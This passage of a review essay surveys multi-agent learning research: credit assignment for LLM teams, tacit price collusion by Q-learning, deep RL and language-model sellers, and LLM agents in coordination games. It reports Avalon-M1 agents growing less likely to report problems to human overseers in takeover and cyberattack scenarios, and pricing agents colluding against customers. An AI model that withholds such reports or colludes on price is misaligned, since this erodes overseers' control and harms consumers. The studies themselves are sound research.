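*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which each model writes an answer and a program called a router picks one. If only the chosen model gets the reward, the private utilities add up to the world utility, as under equal division in the bar, but they are not aligned with it. Suppose the router picks model 1 with probability 0.8 and both models' answers are correct. Model 1 then receives 0.8 on average, although its contribution is zero, because without it the router would have picked model 2's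 correct answer. Model 1 can increase its own reward and reduce model 2's by getting the router to pick it more often.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule biases each model's learning by exactly the reward it takes from its competitors. They also prove that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the model's own output introduces no bias, so a contribution signal can improve on the shared reward only by reducing noise. They then trained teams of three-billion-parameter models on school mathematics problems. Teams of three showed no clear difference between the signals, but models in teams of nine learned faster from a contribution signal than from the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. This fits the idea of learnability, since each model's reward in the larger team contains noise from eight others instead of two.

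Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is based on the pair's result minus the result when the Solver answers alone. This is a difference utility with the null action, except that the Solver can react to the Thinker's absence. The Solver has no equivalent, because the pair would have no answer without it. Its credit is based on a mixture of the pair's result and its result alone.

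With the same optimiser, all four models tested scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with the counterfactual signal than with the shared reward. The counterfactual signal did better in 13 of 18 comparisons across all the test sets. But when Li and colleagues used a different optimiser, one model scored 84.4 per cent on MATH500 with the counterfactual signal and 87.0 per cent with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and the counterfactual method used extra computation. The results suggest a small benefit at most, which may depend on the optimiser.

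*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise method that replaces a single message. The teams' log contains everything the agents read, so the researchers could go back to any message, substitute another that the same model might have written, and run the rest of the team again. A message's credit is the average reward that follows it minus the average reward that follows the alternatives. This is close to the aristocrat utility, but it uses a few sampled messages instead of all possible actions. Because later agents respond to the new message, the method also works for teams with leaders and followers, which the NASA group's shortcut could not handle.

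They tested it on pairs in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. They ran training five times for each method and limited each response to 512 tokens (short pieces of text).

| Training signal | MATH500 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 69.3 | 92.9 |
| One shared score per run (MAGRPO) | 74.5 | 93.4 |
| Counterfactual credit by re-running | 82.8 | 93.4 |

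The gain was large on MATH500 but almost zero on GSM8K's easier school problems. In a second comparison, with longer responses and one training run per method, counterfactual credit improved the starting model by an average of 2.3 points across four test sets, compared with 1.2 for MAPPO. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on the setting.

The method also has trouble with long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues checked how reliable the credit was by splitting the re-runs in half and comparing how each half ranked the alternative messages. For the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Noise roughly doubled from the shorter chain to the longer one, but the real differences between messages shrank by a factor of about 25. When an early message hardly affects the final answer, there is little credit to measure, however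 accurate the method.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses no individual credit. An agent in the role of chief executive hires up to eight specialists, which share files and coordinate through a message board. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, and every token they write receives the same collective signal. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out tests rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. A collective reward can therefore train a team of up to nine agents, although this doesn't show whether counterfactual credit would have trained it faster.

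Their safety tests also show that any aligned utility gives agents no reason to do things that G leaves out. Throughout training, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions. But they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because nothing in training rewarded such reports, though they did not isolate the cause.

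### Sellers that could undercut each other

Competing sellers have opposed interests, and better learning does not necessarily increase their joint profit. Suppose two sellers with no costs serve ten customers. Each seller can charge 2 or 3, and its private utility is its own profit. All ten customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

| Own price | Profit if the rival charges 3 | Profit if the rival charges 2 |
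|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |

In a single round, each seller earns more by charging 2, whatever the other does. When both do this, each earns 10 instead of 15. If G is the sellers' total profit, this is a tragedy of the commons, but if G is what the customers save, it is the better outcome.

Repetition makes the high price possible. Suppose that after one seller undercuts the other, both charge 2 for two rounds and then return to 3. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, undercutting is worth 20 + 10γ + 10γ² over the three rounds, and keeping the high price is worth 15 + 15γ + 15γ². Keeping the high price is better if γ is above about 0.62. At γ = 0.95, it is worth 42.8, compared with 38.5 for undercutting. Sellers that remember recent prices and care enough about the future can therefore keep prices high without any agreement. Economists call this *tacit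 collusion*, and they call prices above the single-round equilibrium *supracompetitive*.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) had tabular Q-learners play a smoother version of this game. The sellers repeatedly set prices at the same time, and each one's state consisted of recent prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the market as having constant costs and logit demand. Under logit demand, customers choose between sellers by a formula like the one for Boltzmann choice, so a slightly cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them.

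The algorithms consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. To find out why, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to respond to undercutting with temporary punishment. According to the survey, Klein (2021) also found collusion among Q-learners that took turns setting prices.

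### High prices without punishment

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes kept the payoffs the same but changed which estimates the Q-learner updates. Under *asynchronous* updating, a seller updates only its estimate for the price it charged, much as a bar learner does for the night it attended. Under *synchronous* updating, it also works out what it would have earned at every other price and updates all its estimates. When sellers gave no weight to future profits, synchronous updating led to competitive prices, whereas asynchronous updating could lead to near-monopoly prices. The threat of later punishment cannot influence sellers that ignore future profits, so something else must have kept those prices high.

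The two-price market shows how this can happen. Suppose both sellers estimate that charging 3 earns 15 and charging 2 earns 10, based on rounds in which they happened to charge the same price. Both then prefer to charge 3. If one seller experiments with 2, it earns 20, but with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for 2 rises only from 10 to 11, so it returns to 3. The estimate passes 15 only after seven such experiments. If exploration ends before then, both sellers keep charging 3, although either could earn more by undercutting. A synchronous learner would raise its estimate for 2 in every round in which its rival charged 3, even without experimenting, and would soon start to undercut.

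So the high price can persist because sellers compare estimates made at different times. If they experiment often and independently, the low price earns at least 5 more on average than the high price, however often the rival charges each. This fits another result in the survey, that Q-learners do not collude if they explore enough.

Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut helps to tell these explanations apart, because a seller with no memory of prices could not respond with a planned punishment. Their sellers did respond to the cut, so poor exploration alone does not easily explain their results. But a high price in a simulation is not enough to show that sellers have learned to punish, so researchers need to test how sellers react to a price cut.

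*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical barriers to using Q-learners: they often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. A company may not be willing to experiment with its prices for that long. It could train the algorithm in a simulator instead, but in one study the survey reports, collusion broke down when researchers moved the learned policies from the training environment to the market. The survey also finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

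### Deep learners set prices

According to *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most studies of algorithmic pricing use tabular Q-learning and argue that if simple algorithms can learn to collude, more complex ones will pose an even greater risk.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests this by running the tabular learner and three deep learners in the same three markets. Two of the deep learners, deep Q-networks (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC), are *off-policy*, which means they can learn from old experience. The third, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is *on-policy* and learns from its recent behaviour.

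| Market | Tabular Q-learning | Deep learners |
|---|---|---|
| All customers buy from the cheapest seller | Collusion, or different prices for the two sellers | The same for most; one version of PPO was sometimes competitive and sometimes collusive |
| Sellers have limited capacity | Collusion | Collusion in all cases |
| Logit demand | Collusion | Collusive in some cases, competitive in others |

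PPO colluded less than the two off-policy learners and the tabular learner, so better learners do not always collude more. The study attributes this to the way PPO explores while learning. Collusion also depended on the market, since every algorithm colluded when capacity was limited.

Other experiments show that deep learners can reach high prices. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), sellers using PPO and DQN charged supracompetitive prices without being instructed to. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that Hettich replaced the tabular learner with DQN in a market like Calvano and colleagues' and found that DQN could reach collusive outcomes faster. A stronger learner may therefore collude without long training in one market but compete more fiercely in another.

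### Language models set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used language models as sellers, which don't need to learn pricing from scratch. Each model receives instructions and a record of past prices and profits, and replies with its next price. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers traced the high prices partly to the models' concern about starting a price war.

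According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), earlier work showed that such agents collude across variations in the prompt and may do so faster than reinforcement learners. Prices can still vary a good deal with the wording, even if they stay above the competitive level under every prompt. But the paper criticizes existing studies for typically putting identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, whereas real competitors differ.

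Differences between sellers could matter in the two-price market because the two-round punishment works only if both have a γ above about 0.62. If one has a γ of 0.95 and the other 0.5, the impatient seller gains by undercutting, despite its rival's patience. Experiments in which a model plays against a copy of itself avoid this problem, since both sellers usually weight future payoffs equally.

### A robust tendency or an artefact?

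The tendency toward high prices may be robust, because tabular learners, deep learners and language models have all reached them in several kinds of market, and these algorithms have little in common. Outdated entries in a Q-table, for example, cannot explain high prices set by a language model whose weights stay fixed. The payoffs also make high prices possible, because patient sellers in a repeated game can sustain them in equilibrium.

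The high prices may be an artefact of the learning method, because the same payoffs produce competitive prices after a change in the update rule, the amount of exploration or the type of deep learner. Some of the high prices arise because sellers have not learned that a price cut would be profitable, so these prices might disappear if a better learner entered the market.

Both are partly right because they concern different claims. The evidence supports the claim that many kinds of learner can reach supracompetitive prices without being told to collude, but not predictions of how high prices will be in a given market or the assumption that punishment is always the cause. A regulator would need to test the algorithms companies actually use, preferably against different competitors.

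### Which findings carried over

For teams with a shared goal, the findings about alignment carried over best. Rewarding agents for success at their teammates' expense leads both Q-learners and language models away from that goal, while team rewards and properly built difference utilities lead them toward it. The speed advantage of difference utilities varied, with groups using them learning more than 30 times as fast in the 1999 bar problem but three language models gaining no clear advantage. An inaccurate critic can make learning worse. The advantage tends to matter more in larger teams, provided the counterfactual estimates are accurate.

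The incentive structure of the pricing games, including the temptation to undercut and the possibility of deterring it, carried over to stronger learners. The price that sellers reach, and how long they take to reach it, depend on the learner. Results from tabular Q-learners are therefore useful for finding out which outcomes are possible, but they don't reliably predict which one a different algorithm will reach.

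## Language-model agents in the same kinds of game

Stronger reinforcement learners differ from the bar learner mainly in degree. They too start with few habits and adjust themselves to whatever reward the experimenter chooses. A language-model agent usually starts with habits from its training on human writing and as an assistant, and it adapts only through its prompt instead of adjusting itself to the reward.

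A bar learner's choices depend only on its private utility, g, because it receives no other information. For a language-model agent, g is a few sentences in a prompt that may also contain a story, a role and a record of past rounds. The agent may act on those sentences, or it may do whatever is usual in situations that sound similar. The utility it in effect pursues can therefore differ from the payoff the experimenter stated, and a bad group result no longer shows that the stated payoff was a bad choice. Ferrarotti and colleagues connect this to a long debate in psychology over whether character or situation better explains a person's behaviour.

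A "more sophisticated" agent also becomes harder to define. It may contain a larger or better-trained model, reason more before it answers, or change its behaviour more readily in response to what happens. The bar learner adapts every week without reasoning, whereas a large language model can reason at length and still play every round the same way.

### When the payoff is only a sentence

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely five language models follow the payoffs of a game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

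If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at a risk of 0.1 and 4 at a risk of 0.9. Reaching the target is therefore worth the cost only if p is above one half, and at p = 0 players gain nothing by contributing.

The basic prompt explains the rules and says that the group "must" reach the target, but never states a player's goal. Huynh and colleagues also tried neutral wording, first alone and then with an opening instruction to the agent to care only about its own final cash payoff. Each figure in the table is the average contribution per player across ten games.

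| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Neutral wording, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, risk 0.1 | Goal stated, risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
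| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With the basic prompt, three of the five models paid about half of their money to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen, Grok 4.20 paid nearly all of its money, and GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money. Neutral wording changed little. Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless payments, but not those of Grok 4.20. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at low risk to the equal share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably give up 20 units to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, so the contributions at a risk of 0.1 are weaker evidence than those at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the goal.

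They also asked the models, in separate calls, whether contributing 2 in every round and reaching the target paid more on average than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed. A bar learner cannot show this mismatch between estimates and choices, because its reward estimates determine its choices through the Boltzmann formula. A language model's correct estimate in one reply need not affect its action in another.

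The models reacted more to their partners than to the risk, though rarely in the way that would have earned them the most. Each played 200 games beside five scripted partners. A model played the exact best response in only 186 of these 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the equal share. When the partners never contributed, so that the target was out of reach, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still contributed 11 or 12 units on average after success had become impossible.

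When Qwen3-235B played with copies of itself, it usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six players who do this collect 108 units and miss the target by 12. Its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, although when the risk was high each player would have been far better off paying the last 2 units.

More reasoning may help an agent pursue its stated payoff without helping the group. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models were more inclined to free-ride in public-goods games, where each player decides how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. Each player gains by letting the others contribute, so the private payoffs are misaligned with the total. An agent that pursues its own payoff more effectively therefore does more harm to the group, as in the version of the bar where only one night counts.

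Copying successful agents can have the same effect. Two players in the same game face the same pool and the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less earns more on average, unless the catastrophe is certain. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations whose members tend to switch to whichever model earns more. In a population of six, this process favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 0.9, the resulting groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for models drawn at random. In a population of 30 with changing groups, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. There, a low contributor also competes with agents from other groups, and its low contributions do not put their savings at risk.

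### Seven small models and a well-set coin

Johnson varied adaptation more systematically, using the seven forecasting agents introduced earlier. The agents use six different small models, with two agents sharing a model, and compete for a resource with room for one to six of them. As before, q is a model's forecast that there will be room, and p sets how closely the agent follows that forecast.

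Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Learning | Grouping | How he obtained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Calculation |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Simulation |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Simulation |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Simulation |

Learning again changes only p. A program sorts agents with similar values of p into factions and lets an agent defect when its loyalty is low. Johnson ran each simulated level 20 times at every capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

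When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When there was room for more than about 60 per cent, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest, close to zero. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms. He advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to install identical cheap software, and a city with seven cars and five charging points to invest in diverse models that learn.

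At level 1, no language model takes part in the decision. Each of the seven agents randomly chooses to try with probability C/7, where C is the capacity, so average demand equals capacity exactly. Setting that probability requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents, and Johnson's other agents know neither. Moving up from level 1 therefore adds sophistication but also takes away the correct rate of attendance.

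The learning agents also have a rate built in. Their starting values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they form opposed pairs such as 0.83 and 0.17. If both agents in a pair have the same forecast q, their probabilities of trying add up to

[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] + [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)] = 1

whatever q is. Three such pairs and the agent at 0.5 give an average demand of 3.5, half the population, at every capacity. Learning can change this, and the six models' forecasts differ, but Johnson reports that demand stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

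Seven fair coins have the same average demand. The table compares them with the coins of level 1, using the binomial formula.

| Capacity | Overloaded rounds, coins set to C/7 (%) | Overloaded rounds, fair coins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 94 |
| 2 | 32 | 77 |
| 3 | 35 | 50 |
| 4 | 36 | 23 |
| 5 | 36 | 6 |
| 6 | 34 | 1 |

Like levels 4 and 5, the fair coins do worse when capacity is below half the population and better when it is above. At a capacity of 1, Johnson measured overloads in 91.5 per cent of rounds at level 5, and fair coins would give 94 per cent. The crossover near one half therefore requires neither intelligence nor learning, and appears in any population whose demand stays near one half whatever the capacity. Fair coins do better when capacity is abundant partly because they leave some of it unused, which a count of overloads does not penalise.

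Johnson's comparison of levels 4 and 5 is sounder, because both use the same models, learning rule and random seeds. With 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 per cent of the agents, and increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 per cent. He attributes the reduction to smaller factions. Seven agents that move together can swing demand between 0 and 7, while two opposed factions of three keep it steadier. That explanation is doubtful at the lowest capacities, because average demand there exceeds the limit, and steadier demand would leave fewer rounds below the limit.

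He also reports that some individuals benefit when the group fails. At a capacity of 1, agents that follow their forecasts win 84.2 per cent of the time at level 5. But an agent also wins by holding back during an overload, and only 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload. At least 76 of those 84 points must therefore come from rounds in which the agent correctly predicted a crowd and stayed away, so these agents seldom got to use the resource.

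### Larger models in the same game

Unlike Johnson's agents, those in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* were given a description of the game. The prompt included the rules, the capacity, the number of players, recent attendance and the goal of winning as often as possible, and the models replied with a decision and a short reason. With four agents and room for two, large models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Small models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 per cent, and agents deciding by fair coin flips would do so in 31.25 per cent.

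Johnson cites this result as confirmation that more capable models do worse. One difficulty is that the stated payoff does not reward agents for avoiding overloads. The scoring is the same as in Johnson's game, so an agent also wins by staying away during an overload. Suppose that all four agents go with the same probability x. Going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying wins if all three go. The two choices are equally good when

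(1 − x)³ + 3x(1 − x)² = x³

which gives x ≈ 0.65. At this equilibrium, overloads occur in about 57 per cent of rounds. The small models' 53.8 per cent is thus roughly what players who pursued the stated payoff well might produce, and the coin that does better is serving a different goal. In the terms used for the bar, the private utility is misaligned with a world utility that counts overloads. The large models' 72.5 per cent is still higher than this equilibrium can explain. (So is the 91.5 per cent in Johnson's group of seven, where the same calculation gives 37 per cent.)

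The comparison of model sizes is weak for other reasons. The study's 43 runs differ not only in model size but also in group size, capacity, the personalities assigned to the agents and the method of adding randomness. The study reports no confidence intervals for the two headline rates, and another of its results is hard to reconcile with them. With room for two, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to go, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means the average agent contributes to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet the study places 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-player runs in a cluster of 42 agents that contributed to an overload in 21 per cent of rounds on average. If these are the same runs, the two figures cannot both be right.

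The personalities had a large effect. In groups of three large-model agents with room for one, the payoff rule stayed the same and only a sentence or two about the agent's character changed.

| Personality of all three agents | Overloaded rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 |
| Contrarian | 70 |
| Follows trends | 81 |
| Optimistic | 89 |

Agents that each decided independently, with a one-in-three chance of going, would produce 26 per cent. The stated payoff alone therefore predicts very little here. The result also shows that a comparison of models can easily go wrong if the models do not have the same personalities.

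The study did not include a simple learner, but it lists adding Q-learning agents as future work. It also describes an earlier experiment by Takata and colleagues, in which 20 language-model agents that could talk to one another kept attendance slightly above the bar's threshold. Average attendance was thus close to what Arthur found with his forecasters.

### Identical evidence, identical choices

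Current models also crowd together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and let them choose between two servers. In a control experiment, server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so a well-coordinated group would have finished in two rounds. The agents ran on GPT-6 Luna and saw how many requests each server had received. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose A. The ten whose jobs A rejected then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A, so the work took four rounds. When the researchers hid the request counts, the groups finished sooner.

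This is a pure case of Arthur's self-defeating forecast. His customers avoided it because they used different forecasting rules, and learning agents in the bar problem avoid it because each makes its own random choices and soon has its own history of rewards. But copies of one language model with nearly identical prompts differ little from each other.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* gives a formula for the cost of such similarity. If each of N agents goes with probability x, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of attendance is

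N x(1 − x) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With nine agents, a correlation of only 0.25 triples the variance.

In the main experiment, server A failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues first tested whether agents would try A after all 12 in a group had used only server B. Without an explanation of how A might recover, agents running on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in none of their 1,152 decisions. A bar learner would have tried it occasionally. When the agents received a 69-word description of how the server could recover and a more detailed status report, Luna's agents chose A in 58 per cent of decisions and Haiku's in 99 per cent. Luna's groups then completed an average of 7.5 of 8 possible jobs in that round, while Haiku's completed 6.1 because nearly all of their agents went to A at once.

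A second set-up isolated crowding. Nine agents had one round left, and server A could take six jobs and server B two. After seeing a record of a successful request at A, all nine Haiku agents chose A in every group that also had the description, so six jobs were done and B went unused. Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success at A but would have been certain to succeed by switching alone to B. The outcome was therefore not an equilibrium, and the agents' choices were poor for themselves as well as for the group.

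A better rule would not have fixed this if all the agents followed it, since nine agents who all reasoned their way to B would complete two jobs. They needed chance or some difference between them to make different choices. If each had independently chosen A with probability 7/9, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. Either every agent in the group got the same number or each got a different one. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, different numbers spread the requests over both servers and increased the number of completed jobs. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, so the improvement came from breaking the correlation between the agents' choices.

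The problem persisted in more capable models and in models that reasoned. All five models that saw the shared record left capacity unused, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which used a medium amount of reasoning. In an earlier experiment that Ezaki and colleagues describe, reasoning agents all applied the same threshold rule to a shared identifier, so they all made the same choice. Giving the agents private random numbers brought their results close to those of agents choosing independently.

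### Groups of people for comparison

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people in the same game, because a failure by the models might simply reflect a hard task. Each member of a group picks a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players don't see one another's choices. After each round, they learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much. Everyone has the same goal, so this is a case of team utility. The game is difficult because each player must judge how much of the error to correct themselves.

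Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 less than the target. If each player adds 30, the sum is 60 too high. If each then subtracts 60, it is 120 too low. Each should correct a third of the error, but nobody can tell whether the others will do the same.

The comparison covers 18 groups of 2 to 17 players, each playing ten games of at most 15 rounds. The human results come from an earlier experiment by Roberts and Goldstone. The table shows the average number of rounds for people and for DeepSeek-V3, with and without written reasoning. An unsolved game counts as 15 rounds.

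| Group size and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, size of error | 4.3 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 4–7 players, size of error | 8.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 10.8 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| 10–17 players, size of error | 11.1 | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.9 | 14.1 | 13.7 |

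DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning needed fewer rounds than people did in three of the six conditions. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3 in every condition but slowed Gemini 2.0 Flash in five. All the models tested are well behind current ones.

People and models differed more clearly in how they adapted. Over successive games, human groups became faster by 0.6 to 0.9 rounds per game, while most of the models did not reliably improve, even though their prompts contained the entire history. People also changed their numbers less as they neared the target. In the largest groups, 19 per cent of people kept the same number throughout a game, leaving fewer players to adjust, but no language-model agent did so.

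Averaged over the test conditions, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of an error in the next round, and the models corrected 139 per cent. If those rates held in every round, an error of 100 would shrink to 23 and then to about 5 in a human group. In a group of models, it would become −39 and then 15. Both groups would converge, but the models would overshoot each time. A designer can make a bar learner react less strongly to each result by lowering its learning rate α. A language-model agent has no such setting, although Maini and colleagues trained one smaller model to change its number less often by rewarding it for keeping the same one.

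Language-model agents can also match people's average behaviour while differing from them individually. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used such agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 each, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10, and players otherwise earn nothing. They first ran nine open-weight models on a square grid of 625 players, and the models produced very different levels of cooperation under identical payoffs. The researchers then chose Llama 4 for the remaining tests because its average was closest to the human one, so part of its agreement with people comes from that selection.

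Like people, the Llama 4 agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled at a stable level, but they varied much less from one individual to another. On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The Llama 4 agents cooperated in 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. On an irregular network, identical agents that cooperated at random, at the average human rate, would have matched the spread of human behaviour better than the language model did. When the researchers reshuffled the connections every round, the random agents and the language model were each the better match on one of the two types of network.

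The agents also followed different rules from people. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so. On the grid, Llama 4 agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate in that situation. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some of the results more human-like but did not correct this. Predicting how a group would respond to a new payoff requires getting the individual rules right, because a model that matches the group's average behaviour under the old payoff may not match it under the new one.

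### Rule-based agents in a shared fishery

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to run simple agents and language models in the same environment. Ten agents fish in a lake. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock of fish. The stock regrows fastest at half the lake's capacity, when it grows by 5 per cent of capacity per round in a harsh environment and 15 per cent in a rich one. Each agent eats a fixed amount per round, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much. A run ends when the stock collapses or an agent starves.

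The rule-based agents copy the strategies of others who have earned more, with a probability that depends on the difference in earnings. Groups that started out altruistic, with low limits on fishing, lasted longest in the harsh environment, while groups with mixed initial attitudes lasted longest in the rich one. Gupta and colleagues attribute the mixed groups' success to their variety, which gives agents more strategies to copy.

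They then tested seven language models, running each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds. In the harsh environment, the larger models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, showed the same pattern as before, while the smaller ones collapsed early whatever their initial attitude. In the rich environment, mixed groups had no consistent advantage. The choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival there, and the mix of attitudes for only 2 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, often lasted until the 50-round limit, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o levelled off at about 30 rounds because they kept to cautious rules.

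This comparison is looser than it appears, because more than the type of agent changed. The language-model agents could not copy a strategy directly. They read about other agents' results, decided for themselves whom to punish, and voted on a shared rule in words. Gupta and colleagues suggest that mixed groups lost their advantage because the agents could not copy directly. They also gave the language models no payoff formula, to avoid prompting strategies memorised from textbook games. The experiment therefore shows how the models behave without a stated goal, but not whether they would pursue one if given it.

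In a further test with three of the language models, groups that only saw their peers' results survived for 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds of groups with neither peer information nor a shared rule. Groups that voted on a rule without seeing their peers' results lasted 27.1 rounds. Copying successful peers drives the rule-based version of the model, but an explicit agreement did more to help these language models survive.

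### The missing comparison of utilities

Of the predictions drawn from simple agents, Arthur's has held up best. He predicted that a group needs variety because a forecast fails when everyone acts on it. Experiments with language models far more capable than his forecasters confirmed this in its starkest form. Some evidence also supports the claim that agents can harm the group by becoming better at pursuing misaligned payoffs, though the evidence from reasoning models is weaker than headlines about "smarter" agents suggest.

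The bar learner tries every option from time to time, and its behaviour follows its rewards, but neither feature carried over to the language-model agents. They ignored a recovered server until a description prompted them to try it, and several kept paying for protection when the risk was zero. Neither failure is evidence against the theory of utilities, which describes what happens once agents succeed in maximising their own utilities. But a designer can't assume that agents will maximise a payoff because it is written into their prompt.

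The central finding from the bar was that the difference utility and team utility lead to a good outcome and equal division to a bad one. This remains untested for agents that play from a prompt. The experiments above changed the model, wording, personality, available information or size of the risk, but none gave otherwise identical groups different private utilities derived from one world utility, as Wolpert and colleagues did in 1999. The closest evidence comes from the teams of language models whose weights researchers trained with different rewards, but those agents had a learning algorithm that connected the reward to their behaviour.

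An experimenter could run the seven-night bar with language models in two ways that would test different abilities. The first is to explain the private utility in words, so that the result depends on whether the agents act on a stated goal, as GPT-5.6 Luna largely did in the catastrophe game and Grok 4.20 did not. The second is to show each agent only its reward after every week, which is what the bar learner sees. Under team utility, an agent in the best week would have to notice that changing nights had lowered its reward by about 0.03 out of 13.2, while 167 others were also choosing. Under the difference utility, the same 0.03 would be easier to notice because the reward is close to zero. Learnability should matter to language models too if they learn from a list of past rewards, but the flat learning curves in the number-guessing game make it uncertain that they do.

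## What changes when the population becomes very large

Under team utility, an agent in the seven-night bar already finds it hard to notice how changing nights affects its reward, because the reward also depends on the other 167 agents. In a population of a million, almost all of an agent's reward depends on what the others did.

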